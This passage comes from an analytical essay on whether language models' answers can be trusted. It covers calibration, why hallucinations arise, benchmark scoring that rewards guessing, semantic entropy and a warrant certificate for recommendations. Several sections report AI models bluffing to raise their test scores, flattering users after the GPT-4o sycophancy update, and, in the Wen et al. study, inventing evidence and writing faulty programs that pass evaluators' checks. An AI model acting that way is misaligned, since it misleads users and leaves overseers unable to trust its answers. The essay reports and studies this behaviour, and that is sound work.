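- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects, such as cities and plants.
- Use: the model should rely on it when deciding what to write.

The last standard requires an experiment. If researchers reverse a model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry", it should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

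These standards come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, they examined probes that recognised true statements of common facts more than 80% of the time. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently found something that coincided with truth only in the original statements. Herrmann and Levinstein also cite weak evidence against uniformity from other researchers, who found that a model may represent truth differently in positive and negative statements about cities.

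Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They reply that what a system was trained to do does not determine how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, for example, but people came to track the truth because that helped them reproduce. This answers Shanahan well, but it does not show that any model has beliefs. It also leaves other objections open, such as the objection that a model's words don't refer to anything. A sceptic could accept that a model meets all four standards and still deny that it means anything by "ten millilitres".

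A calibrated score would therefore do little to settle whether the model believes its answer. Keeling and Street could accept the score as a good indicator of accuracy and still ask whether it reports a mental state. For Herrmann and Levinstein, it would at most be a reason to look for an accurate internal state, which would then have to meet their other three standards. A sceptic could compare it to a thermometer reading, which can be accurate even though the thermometer has no beliefs. The score would matter more to Dennett, who attributes beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, but only if the model's other choices fitted the score. On any of these views, a parent who has seen a sound test of the score can use it to decide whether to believe the dose.

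### What the reader is told

Most users never see a model's confidence score. They judge an answer by how it sounds, so its wording can mislead them even if the score is well calibrated.

Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4's certainty scores with how assertive its explanations sounded. They had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true, explain each verdict and give an uncertainty score, which they adjusted using known verdicts. To measure assertiveness, they trained another model on texts that people had rated. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rank the explanations identically. When certainty was low, the explanations tended to be too assertive.

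They also asked 467 people in the United States to rate four explanations each. These ratings correlated at between 0.55 and 0.6 with the trained model's, but at only 0.15 with GPT-4's certainty. The 0.15 figure probably exaggerates the problem, because two thirds of the explanations prepared for the survey were versions that the researchers had deliberately made either more or less assertive without changing the certainty behind them. For explanations of medium assertiveness, the correlation was still weak, at 0.19.

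The researchers call the remapped score "internal certainty", but it is derived from a number that GPT-4 wrote when asked. The study therefore compares two kinds of output and does not show that GPT-4 privately doubted what it asserted.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how wording affects readers by showing 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation and asking how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The researchers measured the models' confidence from token probabilities, using the P(True) method for the trivia, and did not show it to the participants.

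In the first experiment, 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own confidence scores did. Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions, which covered the whole range of model confidence and so produced more doubtful answers than most users would see. The models were right on only 55%, 50% and 63% of the questions, so someone who had learned from experience that chatbots are usually right would have guessed too high.

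That does not explain the second experiment, in which the other 179 people read explanations written at three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's own confidence, readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

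A chatbot that opened with "I'm not sure, but" when its score was low could therefore help a parent decide when to call a pharmacist, but only to the extent that the score tracked accuracy. If the score were as inflated as the one GPT-5-mini stated, matching the wording to it would make wrong answers sound confident.

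## Models trained for test scores and user approval

Chatbots that are unsure about a drug dose often name one anyway instead of admitting they are unsure, partly because of how developers measure progress. Developers can't see whether each answer helped the person who read it, so they rely on stand-ins for usefulness, especially test scores and user approval. Both can favour answers that nobody has good reason to believe.

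Usefulness here is what a user gains by acting on a model's answers. She gains one unit if an answer is right and loses L units if it is wrong, where L depends on the stakes. If the model declines to answer, she neither gains nor loses.

### Why predicting text leads to false statements

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

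They trace such errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A base model is one that has had only this training. To explain its errors, they compare writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training data, which we assume contains no errors, and half are false ones picked at random. A base model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every text. It counts a text as valid if that probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false texts. Kalai and colleagues prove that

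share of its own texts that are false ≥ 2 × (share of test texts it misjudges) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid texts, and δ is the difference between the share of the training data that falls above the cut-off and the share of the model's output that does. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, but δ compares the model's output with its training data, not its confidence with its accuracy.

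The proof considers the two kinds of text that the model misjudges:

1. False texts above the cut-off. Each makes up 1/(2E) of the test but more than 1/E of what the model writes. The model therefore writes them at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
2. Valid texts at or below the cut-off. Suppose they make up a share s of the training data, and so s/2 of the test. If δ is small, texts below the cut-off also make up about s of what the model writes. Valid texts can account for at most V/E of this, because there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be false.

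Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training data, and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so the model gets half the test wrong. Here δ is zero, so by the theorem at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the dates the model writes will be false. Someone picking a date at random would also be wrong 99.7% of the time.

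The model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but its output would not resemble its training data, and δ would be large. A base model errs because it is calibrated in this sense. A small δ also does not require any knowledge. A model that gave every possible text the same probability would have a δ of zero, much as Forecaster A was calibrated without looking at the weather.

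For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's lowest possible error rate depends on how many facts appear only once in the training data. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance of meeting something new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that her next bird will be a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts δ and two small corrections from this minimum. For a billion training facts, the two corrections total about one percentage point.

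This explains some hallucinations better than others. Country capitals appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. But most books and articles also appear many times, and models still invent references to them. Kalai and colleagues allow for other causes, including models badly suited to a task. For example, a model that reads text in tokens may miscount the letters in a word because it doesn't process each letter separately.

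Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable once developers go beyond base models. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove that it is. They number all the models and all the questions, and define the right answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number, so every model gets at least one question wrong. Oakes used the same device against deterministic forecasters, by choosing weather that contradicted each forecast. But Mohsin and colleagues count any output that differs from the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucinating in the ordinary sense by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

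### Grading that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, but most tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Guessing a birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average. Developers use such scores to choose their data, training methods and models, so they may end up preferring models that guess.

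Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model mark each reply out of ten. Under its marking instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, counts refusals separately from errors. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible with few wrong answers. The first three rows of the table come from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which compares two of the company's smaller models. The other rows show what a user would gain over 100 such questions if she acted on every answer.

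| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Gain if wrong answers cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Gain if a wrong answer costs 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Gain if a wrong answer costs 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than the other model, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right answer does good, the user is much better off with the other model on these questions, and better off still using neither.

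Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, later tested GPT-5-mini with and without instructions about the scoring. Without the instructions, it answered only 37% of the questions and got 16% of all questions right. When the researchers told it that only right answers would earn credit, it answered nearly every question. Its accuracy rose to 22%, higher than o4-mini's, but its error rate rose from 21% to 77%.

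These figures suggest that it could distinguish, to some extent, the questions it was likely to get right from the rest. If its answers to the other questions stayed much the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously refused, compared with 43% of those it had answered. An accuracy score doesn't reward this ability, which would help a parent deciding whether to call a pharmacist.

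Reporting calibration alongside accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error, but a model that gave absurd answers with 0% confidence would get a perfect score on this measure, as it would on the Brier penalty. A model that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinated.

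### Stating the cost of a wrong answer

The remedy proposed by Kalai and colleagues is to choose a confidence threshold t and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the probability that an answer is right is p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper's example uses 2, but its formula and the 2026 paper both give 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. One with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should answer.

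Some school and university entrance exams have long used penalties like this and told candidates about them. The proposal is to use and state such penalties in the main benchmarks for language models, not only in special tests for hallucination. A model could then guess when the instructions call for a best guess and decline to answer when errors carry a heavy penalty. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers whenever its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and declines otherwise. A tester can check this by comparing right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model for a confidence score.

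Pettigrew used the same arithmetic to decide when a person should believe something outright, but here the threshold, t, determines only whether the model should answer. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer at t = 0.5 and decline at t = 0.75, so a reader who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether an answer is a best guess or a much more confident answer.

To see how scoring affects developers' choices, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing hallucinations on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it declined to answer. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring.

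| | Accuracy, without the check and with it | Accuracy minus error rate, without the check and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 43, 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 5, 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 2, 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 7, 14 |

For all four models, a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, but one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it. The check misses some errors because a model can make the same mistake twice. Gemini's error rate fell from about 28% to 9%, so about a third of its wrong answers remained.

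When the questions included the scoring rules, the check helped every model at every penalty. With no penalty, the researchers told the models never to decline and used the check to pick the better of the two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. The instructions alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, which suggests it had been declining questions it could sometimes answer.

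The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a user with those stakes would have done better if the model had declined every question. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right.

Developers have begun to penalize wrong answers, at least in their own reports. Kalai and colleagues point to the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. This rewards guessing only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, which they consider better than plain accuracy but not right for every purpose. Reporting this score does not show that models have learned to abstain better. Kalai and colleagues also accept that users rarely state a threshold,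 so a model that follows stated penalties may still misjudge the stakes in ordinary conversations.

Training a model directly on such a score may be hard. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, using thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. None gave consistent gains at new thresholds of 65% and 85%. This is weak evidence against the approach, since they trained one fairly small model on only 504 questions per run.

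They had more success leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to show. On trivia questions, they compared the selector with a filter based on the original model's P(True) score, remapped to improve its calibration. The filter let through answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through answers to 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. Out of 100 questions, the selector would give the user about 26 right answers instead of the filter's 16, with between four and five wrong answers either way.

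On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the selector did better than the filter but still scored lower than it would have by declining every question. Terven and colleagues had fitted the selector's probabilities to the trivia questions and did not adjust them for NQ-Open.

### What users approve of

Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so developers also train models on what people like. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users soon reported that it praised almost any idea and supported delusions. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the pursuit of human approval, often by making answers look better without improving them.

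OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company had been trying to make the model's personality feel more intuitive and effective. OpenAI trains its models with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this time it had focused too much on short-term feedback. As a result, the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let more people test models before release.

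In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded it should test for behaviour problems as it would for any safety risk.

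An invented example shows how a useless model can win such a trial. Suppose 100 parents each tell a chatbot the dose they plan to give, and 70 of them are right. One model agrees with everybody, and 90 parents give it a thumbs-up. A second model agrees with the 70 and corrects the other 30. It gets a thumbs-up from 90% of the parents it agrees with but only half of those it corrects, for a total of 78. The first model has the better rating, but it is useless because every parent gives the dose they had already planned. The second turns 30 wrong doses into right ones. If a wrong dose counts as minus two units and a right one as plus one, those corrections are worth 90 units.

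Ratings collected a week later might reverse the result, because some parents would have learned by then that the first model had let them make a mistake. But a parent whose child recovers despite the wrong dose may never find out, and so may remain satisfied.

Paid evaluators can also mistake wrong answers for correct ones. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and then gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming tasks. The models had learned, among other things, to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

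When training leads evaluators to approve more wrong answers, approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and evaluators approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 67% of the approved answers are right. If training raises the approval rate for wrong answers to 64%, only 56% of the approved answers are right. Evaluators now approve more answers, so a developer who tracked only approval would think the model had improved, even though it is no more accurate.

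Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. When Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues did this with five models in 2025, error rates on various tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially if the user seemed sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those scores could easily have missed the problem.

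### Whether the outputs are bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshitters from liars, who care what the truth is because they want to hide it. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what she says is true, as long as it makes the right impression. Bullshit can therefore be true, just as a dose given in a horoscope can be correct.

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's outputs are bullshit in this sense. They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model is trying to perceive the world and failing. In their view, the model is designed to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it, without regard for truth. They distinguish soft bullshit, produced without concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They claim that ChatGPT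 produces at least soft bullshit, which doesn't require the model to have intentions.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, applies the charge to training on human feedback. He doesn't think language models have beliefs or intentions either, but argues that their outputs can still function as claims to know something. Such an output is bullshit if how confidently the model states it depends on the reward for making a good impression rather than on the evidence. In his example, a chatbot without access to a clock told a user that it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user objected, it apologised and admitted that it couldn't know. The apology would please a doubtful user whether or not the first answer had been right, so it needn't be a sign of honesty.

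DeVilling also argues that calibration would not fix the problem. Suppose a model answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70% and gets 35 right, which makes it perfectly calibrated. If it begins every answer with "The answer is", readers who trust it will still be wrong 30% of the time, with nothing in the wording to warn them. To assert something is to present oneself as in a position to make the claim, and at 70% confidence the model is not. He wants models to assert things plainly only when their confidence is above 90%, and to qualify their answers or openly admit doubt at lower levels.

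Experiments by Steyvers and colleagues showed that the point about wording is sound, but the standard for asserting something is unclear. Someone who says "The shop shuts at six" may be only 85% sure, and few people would accuse her of breaking a rule. If the required confidence rises with the stakes, the same plain sentence could be acceptable in answer to a trivia question but not a question about a drug dose. A calibrated score would then help the model follow the rule, though it wouldn't be enough by itself.

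One reply to the charge of bullshit is that a model scored on truth isn't indifferent to it. A right answer on SimpleQA earns a point and a wrong one doesn't. If Kalai had been born on another date, a different answer would have earned the point on the same test. A student who guesses in an exam isn't indifferent to the truth either, since she hopes to be right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater's point about producing humanlike text fits a base model better than one that developers have since trained or selected for correct answers.

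People often prefer an answer because they can see that it is right, so their approval also carries some information about truth. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback has reduced certain hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. DeVilling's claim that the preferences used in training don't encode truth at all is more plausible where people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

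The reply still leaves a gap between truth and warrant. Right-or-wrong grading makes a model sensitive to the truth but not to whether it has enough evidence to answer. Scoring that penalizes wrong answers also makes it sensitive to its chance of being right, which removes much of the incentive to bluff. This scoring doesn't require the model to have reasons, so it would satisfy a reliabilist more than someone who thinks justification requires understanding.

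A defender of the charge can also say that only the people who wrote the answer key care about truth. The model responds to whatever earns points, even when the key is wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that the language models used to grade some benchmarks sometimes accept long, incorrect answers. But the way developers train a model doesn't settle what it has learned, as Herrmann and Levinstein argued by comparing training with evolution. A model trained for approval might learn to track the truth because true answers usually please people, and one trained on an answer key might learn what graders tend to accept.

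Testers can investigate this by asking questions where the true answer differs from the pleasing one. They could ask for the dose for a 20-kilogram child ten times, with the parent mentioning a different preferred number each time. A chatbot that looks up the dose should answer ten millilitres every time, while one that picks answers likely to please should move towards the parent's number. The test could distinguish two chatbots whose ordinary logs were identical. However, it would show only how they respond to this kind of pressure, and developers can train a model to pass a sycophancy test like any other test.

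## Recommendations with no correct answer to check against

A tester who knows the right dose of a medicine can catch a chatbot that changes its answer to please parents. Many other questions have no known correct answer. A college that asks a chatbot whether to give its new students laptops or tablets will never see how the same students would have done with the device it didn't buy. Calibration compares stated confidence with outcomes, so nobody can measure it for this kind of recommendation.

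Usefulness here is the number of students who get the device that suits them better, minus the number who would have got it if the college had chosen without the model. The college can estimate this, for example by asking students a year later, but can't observe it directly.

Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in the model's own answers, mainly by checking whether they agree with each other.

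### From majority votes to semantic entropy

In 2023, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published self-consistency, a method that asks a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. If the model's wrong answers vary widely, the most common answer is more likely to be right than any single attempt. SelfCheckGPT, published that year by Potsawee Manakul and colleagues, uses the same idea to find doubtful claims. If other samples from the model contradict a claim, it may be false. Ding (2026) points out in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that self-consistency began as a way to raise accuracy, and that developers only later started to treat agreement as a confidence score.

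Agreement is hard to count when a model can word the same answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a solution in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model makes this judgment.
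3. Calculate how widely the answers spread over the groups.

In the simplest version, pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and

semantic entropy = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose a parent asks about fever syrup ten times. The chatbot answers "10 ml" three times, "ten millilitres" twice, "two teaspoons" once, "15 ml" three times and "20 ml" once. Six answers mean 10 ml, three mean 15 ml and one means 20 ml, so the semantic entropy is

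−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all meant different things. Grouping the answers by wording instead would give 1.50, which exaggerates the disagreement.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wording. Some of its mistakes came from how it grouped answers. For example, when a model was asked when a television service had launched, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and wrongly treated the model as unsure.

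Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right protein variant on one run and a different variant on the next. They say the method does not help when a model is systematically wrong. If the chatbot had answered "15 ml" all ten times, the semantic entropy would have been 0.

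The researchers also needed questions with known answers to measure how well semantic entropy worked. A college that applies the method to the laptop question has to assume that agreement among the model's answers is as good a sign there as it was for trivia and science, and it can't check that assumption.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

A stable error is a wrong answer that a model gives every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's main answer with 15 further samples and counted an error as stable if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors as the smaller ones or slightly more. Stable errors can therefore make up a growing share of errors as models improve.

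Semantic entropy is almost useless for detecting stable errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. In tests on four models, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for stable ones, where 0.5 is chance. A stable error has an entropy close to 0, so even a right answer can hardly score lower. P(True), which doesn't rely on agreement between samples in the same way, had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on stable errors.

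Ding's study shows how often a model can repeat the same wrong answer to a hard question. In a graduate course, 53 people collected 265,000 answers from language models, 50 at a time, to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems. In 77% of cases on the science questions, which offer four options, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate.

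The 48% figure is rough because participants wrote their own prompts, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and some answer keys may be wrong. But Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions and again found that gpt-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases. Repeating a question word for word can't reveal this, because the options stay in the same order.

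Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model made stable errors. Ding found more overlap. Of 46 science questions, gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of these, when chance would predict about five. The format explains part of the difference, since a four-option question has only three wrong answers. Ding's sample is also small. Still, a college that gets the same advice from two companies' chatbots should not count it as two independent opinions.

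Training or prompting a model to reason can make its mistakes more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question agreed. In the syrup example, the four wrong answers form six pairs, three of which agree, so the rate is 0.5. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems.

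Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so Althoubi does not conclude that reasoning makes voting worse overall. A user of a reasoning model should expect fewer wrong answers, but when she gets one, she is less likely to see disagreement that would warn her.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found the same pattern on a law school entrance test. Voting over five samples did not change the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1 on 77 questions, and the paper reports that the best models repeated their few errors in all five samples.

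Agreement still carries some information. In all 12 of Ding's comparisons, it correlated positively with accuracy (0.20 to 0.59). *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that highly consistent answers were right between 42% and 83% of the time, and concluded that agreement is a matter of degree and never certifies an answer. If the chatbot recommends laptops ten times out of ten, the college should be somewhat more confident in the recommendation, though nobody has measured how much more.

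### A certificate with four tiers

Shai Vardi and João Sedoc go beyond repetition in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, published in September 2026. They want to know how far a recommendation holds as its context changes. Their scheme covers choices between two options, and sorts recommendations into four categories:

- No Warrant: the recommendation lacks support even in the context the user asked about.
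- Conditional Warrant: it has support there, but not in every reasonable narrower context.
- Basic Warrant: it has support in every reasonable narrower context, but not in every reasonable wider or neighbouring one.
- Strong Warrant: it has support in all of them.

Vardi and Sedoc use "warrant" more narrowly than philosophers do. They take the idea from Plantinga but apply it to a recommendation in a context, not to a belief. They leave "support" and "reasonable" undefined, as philosophers often do with basic terms, and add that a tester must decide whether a context is reasonable without considering whether the recommendation survives it.

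To estimate support, they propose a "reliance certificate", which is a record of how the model's preference behaves in four tiers of tests.

| Tier | What the tester changes | Example for the college | Category if the preference first changes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The same question, ten more times | No Warrant |
| 1 | The wording | "Is a tablet or a laptop better?" or "Which is worse?" | No Warrant |
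| 2 | The context, to a narrower one | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| 3 | The context, to a wider or neighbouring one | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

If the preference never changes, the recommendation gets Strong Warrant. One change is enough to fail a tier, however many other tests the model passes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model recommends laptops for college students. Its answer is "laptop" in all ten repetitions, so it passes tier 0. The answer is still "laptop" when the tester swaps the order of the devices, and "tablet" when she asks which is worse. Both answers reflect the same preference, so it passes tier 1. It also recommends laptops for engineering students, history students and every other narrower group she tries, so it passes tier 2. In tier 3, it recommends laptops for high-school students but tablets for primary-school children.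 The recommendation therefore gets Basic Warrant, and a college can follow it for its own students but shouldn't extend it to a primary school.

If the model's output for illustration students had instead been "tablet", the recommendation would have received Conditional Warrant, whatever happened in tier 3. Laptops could still be right for students in general, but the college should find out how many illustrators it has. If 100 of the 1,000 new students are illustrators, and tablets do suit them better, buying them tablets would give 100 more students the right device than buying laptops for everyone.

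The first two tiers are deliberately strict. A model that outputs "laptop" nine times and "tablet" once gets No Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc do not consider this variation a defect in the model, because it may correctly reflect that the two options are nearly equal.

### How the categories compare with human judgments

Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 questions on 22 everyday and professional topics, choosing topics without a readily verifiable answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 generated most of the variations, including eight narrower and eight wider contexts for each question. Seven models then answered everything. Separately, 63 people chose between the options in the original questions, with about 21 people answering each one. Human consensus on a question is

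c = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who chose each option. A split of 15 to 5 gives a consensus of 0.5.

The researchers also used 40 questions that experts had graded in advance. The questions came in ten sets of four, with one question for each category. Experts wrote five of the sets, and the researchers wrote the other five and had experts check them.

| | No Warrant, out of 100 | Strong Warrant, out of 100 | Correlation with human consensus | Exact match with expert grade |
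|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol | 25 | 36 | 0.411 | 60% |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 30 | 31 | 0.497 | 55% |
| llama-3.3-70b | 39 | 32 | 0.585 | not tested |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 43 | 26 | 0.557 | 37.5% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 47 | 27 | 0.520 | 52.5% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 78 | 9 | 0.369 | 30% |
| llama-3.1-8b | 81 | 15 | 0.145 | not tested |

A different Llama model, llama-4-scout, matched 40% of the expert grades. Putting every question in the same category would match 25%, so gpt-4.1-nano's 30% is barely an improvement. The best models do much better, and their mistakes tend to be small. On average, gpt-5.6-sol's grades were about half a category away from the expert grades, compared with 1.4 categories for random grading.

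The certificate also measures something that a model's stated confidence doesn't. Vardi and Sedoc asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one. Both llama-3.3-70b and gpt-5.4-mini reported 100% confidence in their recommendations, but both failed tiers 0 and 1, changing their preference when the tester repeated the question and again when she reworded it. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported only 45% confidence about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, but its answer passed every test.

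Some tiers have much better evidence than others. Adding the rewording tests to the repetition tests made the categories significantly better at predicting human consensus for six of the seven models. Adding narrower contexts improved the predictions for four. Adding wider contexts made no significant difference for any model, although this was a weak test because few recommendations reached tier 3 and then failed it.

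Different models can also categorize the same question very differently. The seven models' recommendations covered all four categories on whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more when estimating a project's cost. According to Vardi and Sedoc, warrant belongs to the recommendation, not the model, so two models that recommend the same option can't both be right if they categorize it differently. A user who sees only one certificate wouldn't know that another model disagreed.

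### What human agreement can show

Vardi and Sedoc have a good reason to expect some link between warrant and human consensus. People who answer a vague question fill in the details differently. When asked about laptops and tablets for college students, one person may think of an engineering student she knows and another of her own child in high school. If laptops are better in both contexts, they are more likely to agree. Vardi and Sedoc also considered whether the link might arise simply because hard questions make both people and models inconsistent. They used the time people took to answer as a measure of difficulty, and controlling for difficulty weakened the link only slightly.

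But people can agree on something false or disagree about something that has a clear answer. In this study they split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, and 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar power does more environmental harm for the same amount of energy, though experts could say a good deal about both questions. Low consensus may therefore mean that people don't know the answer rather than that the recommendation lacks support.

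People and models are also not fully independent, because language models learn from what people write. A popular misconception could produce both a high consensus among people and a stable recommendation from a model. Human agreement would then have the same weakness as agreement between two chatbots that share an error.

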